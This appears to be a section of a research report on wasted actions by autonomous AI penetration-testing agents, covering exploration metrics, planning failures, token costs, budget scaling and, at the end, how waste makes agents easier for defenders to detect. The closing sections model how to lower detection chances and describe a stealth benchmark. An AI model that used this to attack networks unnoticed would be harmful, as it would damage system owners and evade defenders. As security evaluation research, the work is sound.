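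A direct route is more suspicious when more wrong turns were available. Suppose that before the run, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has memorised the solution. With 10 equally likely candidates, an agent that hasn't memorised it succeeds at the first attempt 10% of the time, so an immediate success raises the chance of memorisation to 53%. With two candidates, it rises only to 18%. General expertise could also explain an immediate success, because a skilled attacker may recognise the most promising candidate without having seen that particular network.

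The paper's run with only 7 invalid commands out of 79, mentioned earlier, illustrates this. The system gained full control of a machine called Principal, and the researchers praise the run for its accuracy. The machine was released after the models' training data ended, and the researchers checked the logs for leaked solutions. The system completed all 13 subtasks on Principal with each of the four models they tried, so the machine probably offered few tempting wrong approaches.

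To measure breadth, *MazeRunner* draws each run as a graph of decisions and calculates

exploration breadth = Σ max(outdeg(v) − 1, 0)

where outdeg(v) is the number of branches that the agent opens from decision v. A run that moves from one step to the next without branching scores 0. A decision from which the agent opens three lines of attack adds 2.

If the graph is a tree, this sum is always the number of endpoints minus one. When exactly one endpoint is the goal, all the others are dead ends, so the breadth is the number of dead-end branches. *MazeRunner* counts these branches as a merit, whereas an off-path count treats them as waste. The paper is inconsistent about this, though, because it also counts a command as invalid if it deviates severely from the known solution.

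Aimless branching therefore scores well. An agent that launches 20 unrelated exploits at one server and then gives up has a breadth of 19, while a perfect searcher in the search with 10 candidates has an average breadth of 4.5. A dead end counts the same whether the agent abandons it after one command or 50.

The paper's system had the highest median breadth of the three systems compared. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it also completed 47.7% of the subtasks, against 36.2% for PentestGPT-V2 and 34.2% for Claude Code. The paper concludes that breadth leads directly to deeper penetration, but depth could also lead to breadth, because an agent that gets further has more places to branch from. A comparison of three systems cannot show which is the cause.

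There is better evidence that exploring too narrowly can be a fault. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested language models on several search tasks, and simple fixed strategies that balance exploration with exploitation consistently beat them. In one task, which was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, the models often settled near a lower peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts close to it. The paper closely analyzes only one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the fixation described in earlier sections of this report follows the same pattern.

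*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses measures of breadth that are harder to inflate. It tracks how many distinct places an agent visits, how often it returns to them, what share of its information-gathering actions return something new, and whether it finds the object it is looking for. The 20 unrelated exploits would score badly on the last measure but might still score well on new information, because each failure rules something out. An evaluator would therefore also have to check whether that information could have changed the agent's next decision.

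The breadth score is more useful when the evaluator compares it with the breadth of the best plan. With 10 equally likely candidates, an agent that keeps searching until it succeeds should average 4.5 dead ends over many runs. If its average is far above that, it is probably retrying candidates it should have ruled out. If its average is far below, it must have had information that the evaluator's probabilities left out, possibly from a memorised solution.

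## How much of the waste comes from poor planning?

Some avoidable exploration comes from bad planning, and some happens because the agent lacks a tool, doesn't know a technique or mistypes a command. Planning here means choosing what to do next, including which target to work on, which attack to try and when to stop.

Waste would be shown to come from poor planning if the agent already had information that pointed to a better move, or if the waste fell when researchers changed how the agent plans but kept the model, tools and targets the same. Published studies offer some evidence of both kinds, and it suggests that planning matters most in long attacks. However, nearly all of this evidence concerns failed runs, and very little of it counts wasted actions.

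### Agents that already held the evidence

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of waste from poor planning. In one of the 12 vulnerable web applications built for the study, several systems exploited the same flaw and received the same response, which contained a fragment of the site's source code. The fragment revealed a hidden page through which an attacker could take over the server. The researchers' own simple pipeline added this page to its list of weaknesses. PentestGPT tried the page only after failing to exploit known flaws in the site's software components. PentestAgent kept to a fixed list of flaw types and never used the page. All of these systems had the same evidence, so missing information cannot explain PentestGPT's delay.

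A case from Deng and colleagues is harder to judge. On a practice machine called Falafel, PentestGPT obtained the administrator's password as a hash, an unreadable scrambled form. It tried to recover the password by guessing and failed 47 times. The format of the hash pointed to a flaw that made the password unnecessary, but PentestGPT may not have known what the format meant. PentestGPT-V2 connected the format to the flaw using documentation it had looked up, which suggests that the older system lacked knowledge as well as a good plan.

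Agents can also misread the evidence. When Yang and colleagues asked models which weaknesses applied to a target, about half of the errors involved version numbers. For example, models judged that version 5.0.20 was outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written with inequality signs, but answered correctly when it was written in words. An agent that makes this mistake may discard the right exploit even if its planning is sound. Counting every case of unused evidence as a planning fault would therefore overstate how much waste comes from poor planning.

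### Why 200 runs failed

Deng and colleagues classified the causes of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. The targets were the XBOW web exercises, the 13 practice machines from the first PentestGPT study, and GOAD, a practice network of five Windows hosts. Two researchers labelled the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

A failure counted as a capability gap if the agent had the right approach but lacked the tool for it or carried out the approach incorrectly. It counted as a complexity barrier if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but could not work out how to complete the attack.

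| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to join completed stages into one attack | 12% |

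The 58% includes failures of memory as well as planning. Only early commitment and poor balance, which together account for 28% of the failures, are clearly bad choices about what to do next. Failing to join the stages of an attack can result from a poor plan or from lost information.

The sample also contains only failed runs, so it shows why they failed, not how they used their actions. A successful run can include a lot of bad planning. In a failed run, the cause of the failure may differ from the cause of most of the waste. PentestGPT spent much of its run on Tr0ll redoing work, for example, but failed because of a misinterpretation.

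The split between capability gaps and complexity barriers depends heavily on the targets. Capability gaps made up 68% of the failures on XBOW, where attacks are short, while complexity barriers made up 79% on GOAD, where attacks take five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues sampled "proportionally across benchmarks", but XBOW supplies 104 of the 118 targets. If it had supplied the same proportion of the failed runs, capability gaps would have made up at least 60% of the total, not 42%. The sample must therefore overweight the longer attacks, and a different mix could have made capability gaps the larger group.

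### Changing only the planner

Deng and colleagues blame the complexity barriers on agents' inability to judge how difficult a line of attack is. PentestGPT-V2 therefore gives each one a score:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open lines of attack. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the model's context already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same line of attack. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the language model decides which to do. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the line of attack.

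According to Deng and colleagues, adding difficulty estimates cut the rate of complexity failures from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability failures stayed the same. They report nothing else as constant and do not describe the agents, model or runs behind the comparison, so it is unclear whether anything else changed. The 27% and the unchanged 42% for capability failures add up to only 69%, so they cannot both be shares of the remaining failures. If they are shares of the original failures, 31 of every 100 failed runs became successes, and complexity barriers still caused 39% of the remaining failures.

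A better-documented experiment used GPT-5.2 on the same targets throughout and added one component at a time:

| System | XBOW exercises solved | Practice machines captured (of 13) | GOAD hosts captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the new planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

With better tools alone, the agent captured no more hosts on GOAD, but adding the planner let it capture one more. This supports the view that poor planning limits agents more in long attacks. But the planner combines a search tree with the difficulty scores, so the table doesn't show which of them helped. The gain from each component may also depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

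Deng and colleagues counted waste directly when they tuned the rule for dropping a line of attack, using records from 30 runs on other practice machines. They varied the difficulty threshold and the minimum number of attempts:

| Threshold | Minimum attempts | Wasted attempts on hopeless lines | Lines wrongly dropped | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 1.2% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.9% | 73.2% |
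| 0.8 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3.4 | 5.2% | 72.4% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 | 8.4% | 71.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, with a minimum of three attempts, cut wasted attempts by 41% without reducing the number of completed subtasks. Under the second test, those extra attempts were a planning fault, since only the rule had changed. Stricter rules cut waste further, but the agent also dropped more lines of attack that would have worked and completed slightly fewer subtasks. The differences in completion could be due to chance, but they illustrate why the plan with the least waste may not be the best one. For example, PentestGPT-V2 captured all of the 13 machines except PlayerTwo, where the attack required working out an undocumented protocol and the planner dropped this line after three failed attempts.

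The difficulty score can also change for reasons unrelated to the target. Suppose a line of attack has the longest estimated path (H = 1), only speculative evidence (E = 0.3) and no successes. With the usual smoothing, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, its score passes 0.8 after three failures if the context is 70% full, but only after 19 if it is 50% full. The agent may therefore persist with a hopeless attack early in a run, but later abandon one with the same chance of success after far fewer failures.

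### What causes loops?

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) attributes 68% of looping to chains of prompts with no explicit stopping condition, 22% to components that don't share information, and 10% to a tendency to repeat "safe" steps. If these figures are right, most looping is a planning fault in the software around the model, and developers could reduce it by adding a stopping condition.

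But the figures are weak evidence. Huang and colleagues define an agent as stuck in a loop if it repeats a command or process without adapting, but they do not explain how they assigned each loop to a root cause or how many loops they examined. The category also includes runs that ended too early, which a missing stopping condition would not explain. They recorded only one of the six systems they tested, AutoAttacker, as stuck in a loop. In their discussion, they link looping mainly to fragmented memory and missing shared state, even though missing shared state accounts for only 22% in their own figures.

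Their experiments with added components are more informative. They added one component at a time to each of three systems and measured the share of subtasks it completed:

| System | Original | Gain from shared memory | Gain from messages between components | Gain from adaptive planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 12.3 points | 15.6 points | 27.1 points |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 13.7 points | 16.2 points | 11.0 points |
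| PenHeal | 52.1% | 4.2 points | 11.8 points | 20.3 points |

Adaptive planning, which lets an agent revise its plan after a partial failure, produced the largest gain in two of the three systems. In PentestGPT, shared memory and messages helped more, perhaps because it already organised its work in a task tree. Memory was useful in all three systems, unlike in the experiment by Lovelace and colleagues, where the agents had little to forget. Huang and colleagues did not compare the number of loops before and after each change, so the gains do not show how much repetition any component removed.

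The opposite approach is to have one component write a complete plan and another carry it out without changing it. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that this narrows the search and reduces switching back and forth. This may reduce waste, but the agent can't revise its plan in response to what it discovers.

### Choosing from a list of weaknesses

An agent may choose badly because it hasn't found the right weakness or because it found the right one but chose another. *PentestEval* separates these causes by giving the model a list of weaknesses that experts have already checked. The model rates each from 0 to 4 for how useful it would be to attack next, and Yang and colleagues compare its ratings with the experts'.

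The score is the correlation between the model's and the experts' rankings of weaknesses, multiplied by the overlap between their top choices. The overlap is the number of weaknesses that both put at the top, divided by the number that at least one of them put there. For example, a correlation of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.5 give a score of 0.35.

Nine models averaged 0.25, and the best scored 0.34. Ranking the weaknesses by their standard severity ratings scored 0.245, almost the same as the models' average. The experts rated the weaknesses independently and agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement coefficient of 0.98, so disagreement about the right choice does not explain the low scores.

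Yang and colleagues found that the models tended to judge each weakness separately and ignore which one an attacker had to exploit first. In one scenario, the attacker had to gain access to an account before exploiting a more serious flaw, but GPT-4o overlooked this dependency. An agent that attacks the serious flaw too early takes an off-path action.

Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average score to 0.31. The improvement was much larger for two of the stronger models, from 0.28 to 0.48 for Claude 3.7 and from 0.32 to 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1. Telling the models the correct aim of each step raised the average to 0.50. The list of weaknesses was the same in each case, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what to aim for.

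These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably choose better. The scores cannot be converted into a share of wasted actions, because a model that ranks the wrong weakness first may waste one attempt or keep attacking that weakness for the rest of the run.

### A digest of the agent's own attack graph

Another way to test planning is to reorganise what the agent has already found without telling it anything new about the network. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent called CAI. Roughly every 80 tool calls, a program turned the agent's log into an attack graph. It then modelled the attack as a game between an attacker and a defender to find the most promising paths, and added a short digest of the results to the agent's instructions.

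In one version, the program wrote the digest by filling in a fixed template, and in the other, a language model wrote it. All 44 runs targeted the same machine, which had a well-known flaw from 2014, and each run had a 40-minute limit.

| Digest | Successful runs | Average duration | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 (13%) | 16.7 minutes | $2.71 |
| Filled-in template | 3 of 15 (20%) | 22.5 minutes | $0.32 |
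| Written by a language model | 6 of 14 (43%) | 20.2 minutes | $0.12 |

According to the paper's abstract, the digest raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but those are the success rates with two different kinds of digest. Without a digest, the agent succeeded in 13.3% of its runs.

The digest written by a language model cut the cost per success to about 1/23 of what it was with no digest. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of about three. The rest came from the average cost of a run, which fell from about $0.36 to $0.05 even though runs lasted longer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the higher cost without a digest to more tool calls. That suggests the digest reduced waste, but they did not check which calls were off-path.

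The evidence that better planning helps is limited. If the digest had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 2 of 15 and 6 of 14 successes would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The template used similar graphs but helped little, so the graph may have mattered less than the advice the language model drew from it. That advice could include general knowledge about attacks that was not in the log. A simple reminder to reconsider might also have helped a stuck agent, but no group of agents received one. Most of the paper's authors work for the company that develops CAI and the model it used.

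Guidance can also make planning worse. In two games where teams attacked and defended at the same time, teams with a guided attacker lost more matches than they won against teams without guidance. They lost 43% and won 33% in one game, and lost 24% and won 19% in the other. The researchers suspect that the attackers kept pursuing recommended paths that no longer worked.

*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a system that lets the agent query a graph of its findings. The paper cites an earlier study by Happe and Cito, who saw models go "down rabbit holes" because they lacked a global view. The graph still leaves out whatever the agent hasn't found.

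### The same agent with and without a map

The cleanest test would be to run an agent many times with a complete map of the network and many times without one, keeping the model, tools and budget the same. Any waste that remained with the map could not be due to missing information.

The map should show every host, service and flaw, including the dead ends. It should not mark the route to the goal, because that would do the agent's planning for it.

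The waste that disappears with the map still needs interpretation, because an agent without a map can explore well or badly. Suppose an agent on the example network with the two web servers wastes an average of 13 actions without the map and 4 with it. The best plan without a map includes 1.5 off-path actions on average, as calculated in the previous section. The 13 wasted actions then divide as follows:

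- 1.5 are necessary exploration.
- 7.5 disappear with the map, but a better search would have avoided them anyway.
- 4 remain even with the map.

If three of the last four are typing errors and the fourth is a bad choice, planning could account for up to 8.5 of the 13 actions, or 65%. An evaluator who looked only at the runs with the map would find just one planning fault.

Yang and colleagues carried out an experiment that comes close to this test. They used GPT-4o in a pipeline that lists possible weaknesses, removes those that don't apply, chooses one to attack, and then writes and revises an exploit. They replaced the output of the first three stages with the experts' answers, one stage after another, and ran each version three times on all 12 applications:

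| What the experts supplied | Success rate | Successful runs implied (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 11 |
| The list of weaknesses | 50% | 18 |
| Also which of them apply | 53% | 19 |
| Also which to attack next | 67% | 24 |

The list of weaknesses, which shows what is there but not what to do, turned 7 of the 25 failures into successes. Adding the experts' decisions about which weaknesses applied and which to attack next turned another 6 into successes. The remaining 12 runs failed even with the right choices, so the problem there was carrying out the attack. By this count, bad decisions explain about a quarter of the failures, and poor execution explains about half.

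This division is approximate. The paper also counts how many applications were solved in all three runs and how many in only some, and those counts imply higher success rates with expert help, of at least 56%, 58% and 72%. If those rates are correct, missing information would explain more of the failures and poor execution would explain fewer. The experiment measures success rather than wasted actions, and it covers only one model, from 2024, although Lohrasbi and colleagues found planning faults in newer models that also had expert help.

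## What does waste cost in money and time?

An off-path share counts every action equally, but one long network scan can take more time than a hundred file reads. Waste also makes later useful actions more expensive, because the model usually rereads the whole record before each new command. The sums are often small. In a test published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network at a median cost of $168, though the figures don't show how much of that was waste.

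### Weighting actions by cost

To weight actions by cost, the evaluator replaces the count with a sum:

cost-weighted off-path share = cost of off-path actions ÷ cost of all actions in the run

Waste can be measured in tokens, dollars or minutes. In the run of 20 actions from earlier sections, 11 actions (55%) were off-path. Suppose that each of the three network scans takes 20 minutes, each of the four scans for flaws takes 10, and every other action takes 1. The run then lasts 113 minutes, of which the off-path actions take 38, or 34%. The share of time is lower than the share of actions because the slowest actions were on the path. If the agent had spent two hours instead of one minute trying common passwords on the file server, the off-path share of time would be 157 of 232 minutes, or 68%, while the share of actions would still be 55%.

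Waste measured in tokens can differ from waste measured in time. Password guessing runs in a separate tool, so two hours of it may produce one line of output and use hardly any tokens. Reading a large file takes less than a second but can add thousands of tokens. An evaluator should therefore report both time and money.

Wasted time is harder to measure when an agent works in parallel. If one part of the agent searches a useless server while another breaks into the right one, the search costs money but may not delay the attack. The evaluator should count the full price of the search, but only the time it added to the run.

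### How waste builds up in the context

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program around it sends the record again each time. Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens and each action, together with its output, adds another 500. Before action k, the model reads 500k tokens, so over n actions it reads

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500 × n(n + 1)/2

The agent reads about 2.5 million tokens over 100 actions and 0.64 million over 50, so halving the number of actions cuts the reading to about a quarter.

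Measurements of coding agents fit this pattern. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, found that the average record of a solved software problem contained 48,400 tokens after 40 steps, but the model had read 1.0 million tokens over those steps. With 4,400 tokens of instructions and 1,100 per step, the same calculation gives 1.03 million.

This build-up makes it hard to say what a wasted action costs. Suppose the first 50 actions in a run of 100 are useless. If the evaluator charges each action for the tokens the model read just before choosing it, the useless half accounts for 25% of the reading. But without those actions, the model would have read 0.64 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, so they caused 75% of the reading. The first figure is lower because it charges the later, useful actions for rereading the useless output. The evaluator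 should therefore estimate what the run would have cost without the off-path actions.

The most expensive waste is a long, useless output early in the run. If a scan returns 10,000 tokens at action 5 of 100, the model processes them again at each of the remaining 95 actions, which adds 950,000 tokens. At action 95, the same output would add only 50,000.

### Cached input and shortened histories

Providers charge less for the opening text of a request when it exactly matches the start of the previous one, because they can reuse their stored calculations for it. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, put the price of this cached input at 0.05 to 0.5 times that of new input.

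Some agents also replace older parts of the record with a summary. The table shows how caching and summarizing each change the costs in the example. It assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and that summarizing condenses the whole record to 500 tokens after every 20 actions. It leaves out the cost of writing the summaries.

| | Cost of reading, 100 actions (in full-price tokens) | Cost of reading, 50 actions | Saving from halving the actions |
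|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 2,525,000 | 637,500 | 75% |
| Cached input | 297,500 | 86,250 | 71% |
| Summaries | 525,000 | 237,500 | 55% |

Caching cuts the cost of 100 actions by 88%, but waste still makes up nearly as large a share of the cost as it does without caching. Summaries keep the record from growing without limit, so the cost becomes roughly proportional to the number of actions.

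The two methods interfere with each other, because a rewritten record no longer matches the stored text. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured a similar effect by randomly deleting old material from the records of two coding agents. When they left the two most recent turns intact, deletion lowered the estimated cost in 26 of 42 comparisons if all input had the same price, but in none if cached input cost a tenth as much as other input. The agents also fetched deleted material again, in some cases at 7.5 times the normal rate. In a penetration test, repeating a scan whose output had been deleted would take time as well as tokens.

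Occasional summaries should do less harm than constant deletion because they break the match less often, but the study did not test them. More selective trimming may also work better. Xiao and colleagues had a cheaper model remove useless, redundant and outdated text, which cut input tokens by 40–60% and total cost by 21–36% without making the agent less successful. Some of that text came from useful actions, such as a test run that printed a long list of passes before the one failure that mattered, so trimming the record saves money even when the agent has wasted no actions. Adding to the record can have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Lovelace and colleagues, the memory layer nearly tripled the older PentestGPT's reasoning time.

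### ARTEMIS and human professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs and results of agents and people on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to 10 hours. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns work to sub-agents and a module that checks findings before submission.

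The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five models for the supervisor. Each ran for 16 hours, but the researchers assessed only the findings from the first 10, to match the human testers. The costs in the table are estimates for those 10 hours, assuming that money was spent at a constant rate.

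| | GPT-5 | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 16 hours | $291 | $944 |
| Estimated cost of the first 10 hours | $182 | $590 |
| Findings submitted | 11 | 11 |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 |
| Valid findings rated critical | 2 | 5 |
| Estimated cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 |
| Estimated cost per critical finding | $91 | $118 |

The GPT-5 configuration cost 31% as much as the one it was compared with, though Lin and colleagues put the figure at roughly a quarter. They also write that the two found a similar number of vulnerabilities, which is true only if invalid findings are counted. The GPT-5 configuration was still cheaper by a factor of 2.2 per valid finding, but only by a factor of 1.3 per critical one.

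The bills do not show which configuration wasted more. Five of the GPT-5 configuration's submissions were invalid, three of them involving the same type of web application, which suggests some wasted effort. But the only cost breakdown is by component, with the sub-agents costing the most, followed by the supervisor and the checking module. The models' prices also differ, so a higher bill does not necessarily mean more actions.

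The ten professionals made 69 valid findings, some reported by more than one person. At $2,000 per person, that is $290 per finding. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for professional testers, each finding would cost at most $87, not far above the $66 for the mixed configuration. The ARTEMIS figures also exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times.

When a scan turned up something notable, ARTEMIS immediately assigned a sub-agent to investigate it. It ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and at most eight. By contrast, one of the stronger human testers noted a directory server as worth investigating later but never went back to it, although other participants reported it as vulnerable. Investigating every lead in parallel misses fewer findings than dropping some to save time, but the agent's owner pays for all the dead ends.

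ARTEMIS was less persistent once it had found something. It reported minor flaws in a tool for controlling computers remotely, then moved on and missed another flaw in the tool that would have given it control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw. The best of them were more likely to investigate further after a first finding, which takes more actions but can be worth far more than another minor report.

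The researchers then gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found each one with at least one level of hint. For an SQL injection, it submitted only the target flaw when given detailed hints. With only background information, it submitted six findings, none of which was the target. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising what to look for rather than carrying out the attack.

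Two other agent systems stopped much earlier. OpenAI's Codex finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Both had four valid findings per run. Their runs were probably cheap, but only because they left most of the network unexplored.

### TermiAgent and VulnBot

In *Shell or Nothing* (2025), Mai, Chen and colleagues compare their agent, TermiAgent, with VulnBot on targets that both broke into. Some were practice challenges with hints, and the others were more realistic hosts where the agent had to find one vulnerable service among up to seven harmless ones.

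| | TermiAgent | VulnBot |
|---|---|---|
| Practice challenges: time | 19.6 minutes | 17.6 minutes |
| Practice challenges: cost | $0.055 | $0.058 |
| Realistic hosts: time | 11.8 minutes | 63.1 minutes |
| Realistic hosts: cost | $0.007 | $0.100 |

The systems were about equal on the practice challenges, but on the realistic hosts TermiAgent took 19% of the time and 7% of the money. Mai and colleagues attribute this to TermiAgent showing the model only the parts of its memory relevant to the current decision and ranking possible lines of attack to avoid redundant work. This is plausible, since both features should help most when there is more to search. However, TermiAgent also has a library of ready-made exploits, which should reduce failed executions, and the researchers did not measure how much each feature saved.

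The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. For each target, Mai and colleagues used only each agent's fastest and cheapest successful attempts, whichever model the agent was running on. An agent with more successes has more chances of an unusually quick one. If successful attempts were equally likely to take any time from 10 to 70 minutes, a single success would take 40 minutes on average, while the fastest of ten would average about 15. TermiAgent probably had many more successes to choose from, because with DeepSeek-V3 it broke into 128 of 230 realistic hosts, compared with 15 for VulnBot.

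TermiAgent's cheapest runs cost about 40% as much per minute as VulnBot's, perhaps partly because TermiAgent's models were cheaper.

Leaving out failures has the opposite effect because it excludes most of VulnBot's spending. Each agent had five attempts per host, so with DeepSeek-V3 at least 1,075 of VulnBot's 1,150 attempts failed, compared with at least 510 of TermiAgent's.

### Can a larger budget make up for waste?

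When a run costs a few dollars, an evaluator can compensate for waste by letting the agent run longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied larger token budgets with the security company Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and no more than $60.

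AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If half of an agent's tokens are avoidable waste and the rest are equally productive without them, removing the waste should therefore raise the success rate roughly as much as doubling the budget. If 90% are waste, removing it is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, and an evaluator who wanted the same gain without improving the agent would have to pay ten times as much. That might raise the cost of a run from $10 to $100, which is affordable for one target but not necessarily for thousands.

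In some cases, only the token budget keeps an agent from solving a task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take human experts more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. On simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve with more.

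More budget does not help a run that has already made a fatal mistake. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that it first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a hard task:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
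|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $10 | 25 | $875 | $35 |
| $50 | 30 | $3,775 | $126 |

Raising the limit from $10 to $50 adds five successes at a cost of $2,900, or $580 each, because 70 failing runs continue until they reach the new limit. The $10 limit is better for keeping the cost per success low, but an evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do needs the higher one.

### The cost of breaking into Zero Energy

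AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of its hardest network test. Zero Energy imitates a research company's network, and AISI did not plant a way in, though it had done so on an earlier network. Both models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

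*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mai and colleagues put the usual price of a professional penetration test at $10,000 to $20,000. Even if 90% of the $168 had been wasted, eliminating that waste would have saved only about $150. In a single test of this kind, wasted time therefore matters more than wasted money.

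It is less clear whether the budget mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If so, it might also have succeeded by wasting less.

The $168 is the total cost of a typical successful run, and AISI's published figures do not divide it into useful and wasted spending. Comparing runs gives a rough indication of the waste. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run therefore cost about $118 more, which is 70% of the $168. But the fastest run may have been lucky, and it probably contained some waste too.

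To isolate the waste, an evaluator would need to know what every action cost and judge whether it was on a path to the goal. This is unusually hard to judge on Zero Energy because AISI did not design a route that could serve as a reference solution. The models also had to develop new techniques by forming and testing hypotheses, so many of the failed experiments may have been necessary exploration.

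## Does waste make an agent easier to detect?

Every wasted action gives a defender another chance to notice the attack, so waste should make an agent easier to detect. How much easier depends more on the kind of action than on the number, because one network scan can be more conspicuous than dozens of file reads. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers have rarely recorded a real defender's alerts. Instead, they have had language models judge how conspicuously agents behave, and they have counted visits to decoys.

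### The chance of detection

Suppose that a defender notices action i with probability qᵢ, independently of the other actions. "Noticing" here means recognising the action as part of an attack. The defender misses the attack only by missing every action, so over n actions

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

If every action has a 1% chance of being noticed, the 20-action run from earlier sections has an 18% chance of detection. The seven actions that advanced the attack would have a 7% chance alone, so the waste more than doubles the risk.

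Real actions are not equally conspicuous. If the defender notices a local file read 0.1% of the time and a scan 5% of the time, ten file reads carry a 1% chance of detection and a single scan carries 5%. The next table applies assumed probabilities of this kind to the same run:

| Kind of action | Assumed chance that the defender notices it | Actions that advanced the attack | Actions that did not |
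|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| Attempt to break in, log in or gain administrator rights | 1% | 2 | 6 |
| Anything else | 0.1% | 2 | 3 |
| **Chance of noticing at least one** | | **16%** | **24%** |

The whole run has a 36% chance of detection. Both strict repeats are scans, and without them the chance would be 29%. Without the three folder searches on server A, it would still be 36%. The folder searches would look like the larger waste in a plain count of actions, because there are three of them and only two strict repeats.

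The probabilities also depend on how much each action covers. Trying common passwords on the file server counts as one action, but the server might record thousands of failed logins.

A defender may also notice an intruder's presence rather than any particular action, for example during a routine check of who is logged in. This risk grows with the time the intruder spends on the network. If defenders had been watching Zero Energy, with a 2% chance of noticing GPT-6.2 Astra each hour, they would have had a 10% chance of detecting its fastest successful run (5.3 hours) and a 27% chance of detecting its median run (15.4 hours).

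### Repeats are not independent

The formula treats each action as a separate chance of detection, which is often wrong for repeated actions. Suppose an agent runs the same scan ten times, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the first one.

- If the ten scans are independent, the chance of detection is 40%.
- If the defender's software either recognises this kind of scan or doesn't, it will notice all ten or none, and the chance stays at 5%.
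- If an alarm links the scans and goes off at the tenth, the chance is 100%.

A defender may also dismiss the first scan as harmless, and would then probably dismiss the second. The formula remains exact if each qᵢ is the chance that the defender notices action i after missing all the earlier ones. But those values depend on the order of the actions and the defender's habits, so an evaluator cannot take them from a fixed list.

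### Asking models to judge noise

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) measured how conspicuously agents behave. They ran eight models on 14 small vulnerable web services, modelled on mistakes they had seen agents make in real security tests. The agents' instructions did not mention stealth. Three language models then read each run's trajectory and voted on whether the agent had given itself away.

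Of the benchmark's six criteria, noise is the closest to waste. An agent fails it by taking actions that make it more visible without helping it reach the goal. These include redundant requests, tests of hypotheses the agent has already confirmed, and broad searches where targeted ones would be enough. The other criteria cover leaked credentials, damage to the target, setting off defences, leaving identifying marks in the target's records, and mixing private notes into reports.

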